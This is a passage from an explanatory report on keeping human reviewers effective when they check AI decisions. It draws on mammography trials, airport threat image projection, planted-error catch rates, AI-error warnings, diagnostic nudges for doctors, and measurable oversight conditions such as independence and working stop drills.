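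Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software had flagged as riskiest, so they did not simply obey it. Lång and colleagues had wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting a high score to make them more suspicious and a low one to prevent needless recalls. They also warned that proving the AI safe could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time.

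The trial tested the routing, the visible score and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different design, used in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint meeting even if neither of them had flagged it. This also improved on ordinary double reading, but two radiologists still had to read every image.

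MASAI took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that a newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Updating the software while keeping the threshold at 10 therefore changes which cases get a second reader, so operators should test the threshold again after an update.

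The invented council could not cite MASAI to support its routing, because it decides 185 of its 200 daily claims without a human reader. Copying the Swedish arrangement would require more than 200 reviews a day, and the council's office can manage 15.

### Planting known errors

Airport X-ray screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert, many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was a test, and if she lets it through, she sees that she missed one. The software records each result so her employer can see how many test threats she catches.

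It is fairly well established that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. These laboratory studies support planting threats for screeners to find, but they don't show how much planting them improves security at a real checkpoint.

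Wolfe and colleagues also concluded that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. A remedy that makes them more willing will raise the false alarm rate along with the catch rate. With *e* again the share of decisions that are wrong, the earlier condition for review to reduce errors now applies to the rises in the two rates, Δ*h* and Δ*f*. The remedy helps only when

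Δ*h* × *e* > Δ*f* × (1 − *e*).

Each extra percentage point of false alarms cancels three points of extra catches if a quarter of the decisions are wrong, and 49 points if 2% are wrong. Airports can accept the extra false alarms because opening a harmless bag takes a few minutes, while missing a bomb could kill hundreds of people. A benefits office that overturned sound awards at the same rate could easily do more harm than good. It would do better to make reviewers suspicious of particular claims, as the Swedish risk score did with images.

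An organisation can also use planted errors to measure a catch rate. If a reviewer catches *k* of *n* planted errors, her estimated catch rate is *h* = *k*/*n*, with a standard error of about

√(*h* × (1 − *h*) / *n*).

| Planted errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

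After only 20 tests, the council could not tell whether this reviewer catches well under half the errors or more than three quarters, and that affects which claims it should send her. With the earlier costs and a 2% false alarm rate, the threshold for escalation could be from 9% to 17%. After 200 tests, the range narrows to 10% to 13%. Even a reviewer with a perfect score on 20 tests could still miss nearly one error in six.

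One planted claim a day would use a fifteenth of the office's review capacity. At that rate, 20 planted claims would take four working weeks and 200 would take 40, or three times as long if the council wanted a separate figure for each of three reviewers. The council would also have to include planted claims whose decisions are correct, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The software must intercept the planted claims so that no wrong decision reaches a real claimant.

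Reviewers may find planted errors more easily than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes measuring this with a ratio, dividing the share of the machine's own errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors that the checker misses. If the council's reviewer misses 60% of real errors but 40% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. Out of 20 real errors, she would miss 12 rather than the eight expected from the planted-error test.

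Calculating the ratio is slow because an auditor has to find real errors without relying on the reviewer. It is faster to plant among the reviewer's cases old errors that were found on appeal. These errors are real, but they are the kind that claimants notice.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested two kinds of warning in three experiments. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI advised them on 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, in which the colours were split 60 to 40 in one particular direction. The participants then classified 25 more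 pictures without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

In one experiment with 175 students, researchers told some that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong and others that 80% was correct, and gave the rest no figure. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

| What students learned about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
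|---|---|---|
| 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The only clear difference was between the groups in the top and bottom rows, in the later part of the session with the AI. The experiment supports telling people the error rate, but it doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read it misclassified about 17% of the affected pictures while the AI was advising them, compared with 30% for those who did not. After the AI was removed, the rates were roughly 14% and 28%. In the third experiment, however, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

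In the student experiment, the warnings did not noticeably increase errors on the pictures where the AI was right, which is encouraging because false alarms can do a lot of harm. But the participants could check any advice by looking at the colours, and reviewers often have no check that easy. This may be why a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed in the earlier trial with medical students. The online sessions also lasted only about 14 minutes, and a caseworker who sees the same notice every morning for a year may well stop reading it.

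People can also be aware that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which advice to doubt. The students who received no figure estimated that 22% of the AI's advice was wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet they followed its bad advice most often.

### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of a remedy that singles out doubtful cases. The same researchers, working in Pakistan, had earlier measured how much wrong suggestions from ChatGPT harm doctors' reasoning. In the new study, they randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw a behavioural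 nudge, a cue meant to change behaviour without restricting choices.

The nudge told doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests and showed a numerical rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three AI models from different companies would each give a confidence rating for the recommendation. The signal would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

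Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely worthwhile. The score covers all six cases, so it can't be used to tell how many of the three errors doctors caught.

Whether this was a nudge is debatable. If the signal was red mainly on the flawed cases, the doctors got a useful second opinion from other models, not just a reminder to concentrate. The arrangement would then resemble the automated first review in coding agents, except that the doctor sees every case. Its value in a hospital would depend on how often the models flag a wrong recommendation. If they all made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have checked.

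The design needs three extra model ratings per case but no extra staff, although doctors who stop to think at a red signal will presumably take longer. Because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, the trial can't show how doctors would respond if most red signals were false alarms.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The best-known evidence for making people think before they rely on an AI's suggestion comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In the study, 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing one ingredient, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But participants rated the most helpful designs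 worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the guilt of fictional defendants and found that wrong AI advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgment. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit in their heart-sound experiment.

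The veterinary result suggests one reason for the disagreement. If judging first makes people generally less willing to follow the machine, it raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. That can help in an experiment where the machine is often wrong, but do harm with a system that errs in only one case in 50.

The extra time also depends on the job. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, since they had to look at the scan anyway. A benefits reviewer would have to work out the whole award before seeing the machine's draft. If that takes 25 minutes and checking a draft takes ten, judging first on all 15 claims would add almost four hours of staff time a day. Doing it on three claims chosen at random would add 45 minutes. It would also give the council a running count of disagreements. A similar count could have exposed the failing AI in the heart-sound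 experiment.

### Conditions an organisation can measure

Ghanem's July 2026 paper, which proposed the ratio for planted errors, also lists conditions for competent review and pairs each with an indicator. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. The table lists five of these conditions with the evidence that meeting them improves review.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Evidence that it helps |
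|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Catch rate on planted errors, without the machine's help | Recommended; no trial |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue | Recommended; records can show when time was far too short |
| Information | Share of decision records with missing items | Mixed; explanations can also make people accept errors |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of cases with a judgment recorded first; rate of disagreement | Experiments with mixed results |
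| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate against the machine's error rate | Laboratory experiments on rare targets |

An inspector could count something in each of the five arrangements, but only the catch rates show whether reviewers find errors. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on every claim, have a complete file and record her judgment first, and still miss most errors.

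Ghanem adds two conditions that concern the organisation more than the reviewer. Reviewers should be independent of the team that builds or runs the system, which an inspector can check from reporting lines. Someone must also be able to stop the system in time, which the organisation can measure in drills. A drill would be an easy way to find a kill switch that doesn't work, like the one that failed at OpenAI in September.

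The planted-error indicators for skill and vigilance are most useful together. The council could show reviewers half the planted claims with the machine's wrong decision and half with no decision. If reviewers reach the right award on 80% of claims when they work alone but correct only 50% when they see the machine's answer, they know how to do the job. More training in benefit rules is then unlikely to help much, and the council should change how or when it shows them the answer. If they get only 50% right in both conditions, training is the better option. Measuring both rates takes twice as many planted claims as measuring one with the same precision. At one claim a day, planting 200 of each kind would take 80 weeks. A small office would have to settle for a rougher estimate or pool its results with other councils.

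Regular unaided practice, which Bainbridge and the EDPS also recommend, would take the council more time per claim than planting errors. At the times assumed above, working out one claim a day by hand would take 15 minutes longer than checking a draft, or a little over an hour a week. That is a small amount of time if it keeps staff able to take over when the system goes into read-only mode, but no trial has measured how much practice preserves the skill.

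Ghanem also argues that when there are too many actions to review properly, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample than by approving each action. The system would have to be limited to actions that staff can reverse, because an audit finds mistakes only after they have happened. Testers paid less attention after dozens of permission prompts, which makes the claim about sampling plausible. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis and says it would be refuted if an experiment showed that people who approve every action kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose.
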